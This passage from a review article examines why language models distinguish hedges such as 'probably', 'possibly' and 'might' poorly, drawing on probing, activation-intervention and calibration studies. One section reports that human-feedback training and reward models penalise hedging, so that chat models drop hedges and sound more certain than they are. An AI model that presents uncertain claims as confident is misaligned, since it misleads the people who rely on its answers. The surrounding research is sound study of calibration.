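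The recovered order had a correlation of 0.88 with the researchers' own ranking for the larger version of BERT, and 0.77 for both the smaller version and RoBERTa. These results are rough because there were only eight words, and three tied for the lowest rank. One simpler method gave RoBERTa a correlation of −0.38.

The models used such information poorly. Lorge and Pierrehumbert had them fill the blank in sentences such as "If it is often special, then it is at least ___ special", where a weaker word such as "sometimes" is correct. BERT got 35% right and RoBERTa 42%, largely because both often chose "not", which contradicts the rest of the sentence. Ignoring negative answers raised both scores to 88%, but common words such as "always" were often correct by luck. The sentences covered frequency and degree as well as certainty.

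Lorge and Pierrehumbert suggest that scalar adverbs are hard to learn from text because they fit almost any topic, so it is hard to tell from the surrounding words which one the writer chose. When given only a short phrase, RoBERTa ranked the original modal adverb above "not" in 2% of cases. Adding up to 40 words of the preceding text raised this to 57%.

For chat models, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, tried to find the layers that respond to uncertain wording. They used 3,114 pairs of prompts, one labelled certain and one uncertain, and measured the average distance between the activations h at the last token in each layer:

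sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i ‖h_i(certain) − h_i(uncertain)‖

In Llama 3.2 1B, this measure rose from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. Two Qwen models with about half a billion parameters showed the same trend. The researchers conclude that deeper layers increasingly encode uncertainty.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the output of the earlier ones. If the activations for both versions double, the distance between them doubles too, even though the model doesn't distinguish them any better. Sridhar and colleagues didn't correct for this, for example by dividing the distance by the typical size of the activations in that layer.

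The prompts are a bigger problem. Each one asks the model to fill a gap with one of two words, such as "must" or "might", and lists both as options A and B. The two versions differ only in the letter that follows, which is where the researchers measured the activations. The distance may therefore show only that the model distinguishes A from B. The sentences are also opinions on topics such as online privacy, not clinical statements as the paper's title suggests, and "must" in them usually expresses a duty. *Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), a later proposal by the first author, describes tests that intervene on the activations but contains no results.

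Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, intervened on a model's activations. They gave Qwen3-4B stories from Li and colleagues' test of modal verbs, including the hidden-object stories. They used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 20 features that were more active when a story left the answer open and that pushed the model towards "might" or "could".

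Strengthening these features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected 32 of 34 answers that had stated a possibility as a fact. Suppressing them lowered the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on answers that were rightly certain. The researchers infer that the model asserts things by default and that a small group of features overrides this when the evidence is incomplete.

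The same features worked on questions about everyday events. When the researchers strengthened them, the model changed "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire".

This kind of override might explain why chat models are better at deciding whether to hedge than at choosing a hedge. But the experiment contrasted words such as "is" with "might" and "could", and didn't look for features that separate "probably" from "possibly". It also examined only what one small model writes, with its reasoning turned off.

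*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations controls how uncertain its wording sounds. Because a position along one direction can represent a degree of certainty, a model could hold a graded signal internally and still express it in crude wording.

### Do training labels reward the distinction?

Training a classifier to choose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" doesn't reward it for separating "probably" from "possibly" if both lead to "neutral". If this is why graded markers register less reliably, training on graded labels should fix the problem.

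Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) created such labels in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*. They took sentence pairs from an existing collection and asked people how likely the second sentence was given the first. Pairs in the same category often received different probabilities. Models trained to predict these probabilities came close to human performance.

Sileo and Moens built their test of probability words from this data set, known as UNLI. RoBERTa reached its 84.4% after training on UNLI examples, but only 54.6%, barely above chance, after training on MNLI's three categories. MNLI contains "probably" 814 times, so exposure to the word in training wasn't enough. However, the UNLI examples had the same format as the test, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

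BERT can also learn how strongly a writer presents an event as fact. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, trained it on ratings from −3 (did not happen) to 3 (happened). In one example, people rated an event introduced by "may have" 1.4 on average. BERT's best predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.85 or higher on six of seven data sets, and at 0.91 on one of news text.

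BERT predicted the ratings partly by learning the usual rating for each sentence pattern. In one example, the narrator was convinced that some people would end up at a house in Soho but then admitted to having been mistaken. People rated the event −2, while BERT predicted 0.98, close to its average for similar sentences with "convinced". A classifier can therefore learn from graded labels that some phrases are weaker than others without learning to combine a phrase with the rest of the text.

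What a model learns from labels also depends on the instructions given to the raters. In one data set analysed in *Neural models of factuality* (2018), events under modal verbs had negative ratings on average, and those under "will" had the lowest, probably because raters were told to mark future events as not having happened. A classifier trained on those ratings would learn that "will" signals a non-event, which isn't how readers ordinarily understand it.

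Researchers have since used larger models and more data. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, point out that most training data still give each example a single label, and that the probabilities chat models state tend to cluster on a few common numbers. Their method divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and trains the model to spread its probability over them. The estimate is the average of the bin values f(b_j), weighted by the probability p_j that the model gives to each:

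estimate = Σ_j f(b_j) × p_j

If a model assigns 20% probability to a bin at 0.6, 50% to one at 0.7 and 30% to one at 0.8, its estimate is the weighted average, 0.71. Two inputs can therefore receive different estimates even if both have the same most likely bin. The training data combines human ratings with estimates from other language models, and some examples are labeled only with which of two situations is more likely. The resulting models outperformed earlier trained models and prompted chat models on several tasks, but these tasks didn't isolate the effect of hedges.

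Another approach keeps the categories and records how many people choose each one. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements for each of the 4,645 examples in their ChaosNLI dataset. The best models of the time couldn't reproduce how people's answers were split. They were almost perfect where people agreed and barely better than guessing where people disagreed most.

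Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave these examples to seven open reasoning models. For six of them, reasoning brought the model's probabilities closer to the split in people's answers on all three parts of the data. The researchers then had each model continue from reasoning written by the others. On the MNLI part, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 8.7% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the split in people's answers, while the choice of answering model explained 83.3%.

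Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little effect on the probabilities of the rest. That is a little too strong, because almost any reasoning text improved the match with people, though which text it was made little difference. The result fits the idea that training for a single correct answer leaves the other probabilities poorly controlled, but the researchers didn't compare different kinds of training.

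ChaosNLI also measures disagreement among readers, which is slightly different from the uncertainty a graded hedge expresses. A hundred readers could all agree that "probably stable" means a patient has a 70% chance of being stable, but disagree about another sentence because it is ambiguous. A model could therefore learn to predict disagreement without learning to tell "probably" from "possibly".

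### Does "might" stand out because of its form?

A classifier that relies on familiar word patterns could notice "might", which changes the verb, but overlook "probably" and "possibly", which a reader could remove without changing the other words.

The UAT-LITE result supports this only weakly, because inputs without any hedge differed even more. *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021) notes that writers express modality with many kinds of words besides modal verbs, including adverbs such as "probably", but doesn't compare how models respond to them.

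A better test would hold the meaning constant and change the form. "Is probably stable" and "is likely to be stable" express almost the same degree of certainty, but only the second changes the verb phrase. If form is the cause, "likely to be" should affect a classifier more than "probably" does.

Two results count against this explanation for chat models. GPT-4.1 missed distinctions that Korean expresses through verb endings, although the grammar requires those endings. The uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B also affected more than modal verbs. When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened these features, the model described an event as "unusual and impractical" instead of "certainly possible", and 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers changed to "I don't know". At least in the text this model generates, uncertainty isn't tied to one grammatical form.

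### Does prior belief outweigh the hedge?

A model's prior belief can make two hedges look alike even if the model uses both correctly. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence. Suppose "probably" triples the odds and "possibly" leaves them unchanged. A claim that starts at 50% rises to 75% after "probably" and stays at 50% after "possibly", a difference of 25 points. If the claim starts at 99%, "probably" raises it to only 99.7%, so the difference is less than one point.

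If prior belief is the cause, graded hedges should have clear effects on claims that a model can't judge and small effects on claims it is sure about. Belem and colleagues' results partly support this. Chat models matched people well on uncheckable claims, but their answers about trivia statements shifted with whether the statements were true. The question was how sure the speaker was, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify a large shift for trivia.

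Background knowledge influences people's reading too. Jiang and de Marneffe cite earlier research in which people tended to treat an already likely event as factual, even when the sentence presented it only as somebody's belief. A model that ignored background knowledge completely therefore wouldn't read as people do.

Prior belief doesn't explain the difference between "might" and "possibly" in UAT-LITE, assuming the claim was the same in both sentences. Nor does it explain why models rewrite hedged claims as facts, since they do this about as often whether or not they agree with the claim. It also can't explain the result in *Negation Neglect*, where the models mostly disbelieved the invented claims until they were trained on documents that labelled those claims false.

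### Does human feedback teach models to avoid hedges?

Developers commonly improve chat models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident wording, the chat model may learn to leave out hedges it would otherwise have used.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this in models from 2023. GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than strengtheners before training with human feedback, and the reverse was true afterwards. One reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with strengtheners and −1.86 for answers with hedges.

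The human preferences behind such scores were much weaker. In four preference data sets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of losing answers and 4.47% of winning answers. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in losing answers, so people seemed to prefer plain statements to expressions of great confidence. The answers in each pair also differed in other ways, so hedges may have been more common in the losing answers because those answers were worse.

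People tend to treat a plain answer as a confident one. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers with strengtheners. When an answer came with a hedge, they chose to look it up themselves about 90% of the time. A model that drops a hedge to suit human preferences will therefore sound certain.

Reward models still had this bias in 2026. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a major ranking and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

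Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and treated the result as a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed some or all of that direction from the activations h for each new answer:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the amount removed. After this change, the reward models tended to score plain answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong. The reward models therefore already encoded some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but the general penalty for hedging had hidden it.

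Some developers deliberately penalise hedges, because a model can try to protect a poor answer by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a limit on hedges that depends on the length of the description. It multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to about 61%. Because the penalty ignores how strong each hedge is, it discourages excessive hedging but doesn't teach a model to choose "probably" over "possibly".

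Training on human feedback is therefore a plausible reason why chat models hedge too rarely. It could also explain why they choose hedges poorly, since a reward that penalizes every hedge does little to train a model to use the right one. Nobody has tested this by comparing the hedges a model uses at each level of confidence before and after such training. The explanation doesn't apply to BERT-type classifiers like the one in the UAT-LITE test, because they aren't trained with a reward model.

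### Is the readout too close to its ceiling?

UAT-LITE's confidence was 99% for both "probably" and "possibly", but a figure rounded to 99% can be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. With two labels, the gap between their scores is 4.18 at 98.5% confidence and 5.29 at 99.5%. Rounding can therefore hide a difference of up to 1.11 in that gap, which would be enough to raise a probability from 50% to 75%.

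The classifier may therefore have responded differently to "probably" and "possibly" without the percentages showing it. But the ceiling can't explain the whole pattern, because an 85% reading for "might" corresponds to a score gap of only 1.73, well below the range for the other two words.

The ceiling also depends on how researchers convert scores into probabilities. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by the same number so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. On SQuAD 2.0, plain BERT was at least 90% confident in 47% of its answers, but only 70% of those were right. After scaling, none of its answers reached 90% confidence. Hossain and colleagues used this correction elsewhere but report no corrected figures for the 15 inputs. Publishing the score gaps would show whether "probably" and "possibly" really had the same effect.

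Qwen3-4B had a similar problem. When Mazzaccara and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 for 80% of the stories that left the answer open. Tripling the strength of the 20 uncertainty features changed only one of these 241 ratings, although the same features had a large effect on wording. The average rating implied by the model's probabilities fell slightly as the features became stronger.

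The researchers attribute this to the model's certainty about the rating, since it gave "5" an average probability of 95% in these cases. That probability would have to change a lot before the model chose a different number. Another possibility is that other features control numerical ratings. Either way, something inside the model may have changed even when the rating stays at 5.

The ceiling can't explain why chat models choose hedges inconsistently, because their measured confidence varied and word choice has no upper limit. The ceiling matters mainly when researchers judge a model by its top output probability or by a coarse rating.

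### Which explanations apply to which models?

| Explanation | Classifiers | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| The information is missing | Unlikely, since BERT ranks modal adverbs roughly correctly | Unlikely, since models give the words sensible values |
| Training labels don't reward it | Best supported | Plausible, but not tested directly |
| "Might" stands out by its form | Fits one small test | Some evidence against it |
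| Prior belief outweighs the hedge | Doesn't explain "might" versus "possibly" | Supported for reports of others' certainty, at least in 2024 models |
| Human feedback penalises hedges | Doesn't apply | Supported for how often models hedge, untested for which hedge they choose |
| The readout is near its ceiling | Could hide "probably" versus "possibly" | Plausible for numerical ratings |

Several of these causes could act together, and one experiment on classifiers could separate three of them. Researchers would train two copies of the same classifier on the same sentences, one with single labels and the other with human probabilities. They would test both on new sentences with "might", "possibly", "probably" and "likely to be", and record the label scores as well as the percentages. If single labels are the cause, only the copy trained on probabilities should rank the hedges as people do.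 If form is the cause, both copies should respond more to "might" and "likely to be". If the ceiling is the cause, both copies' scores should differ where the percentages look the same.
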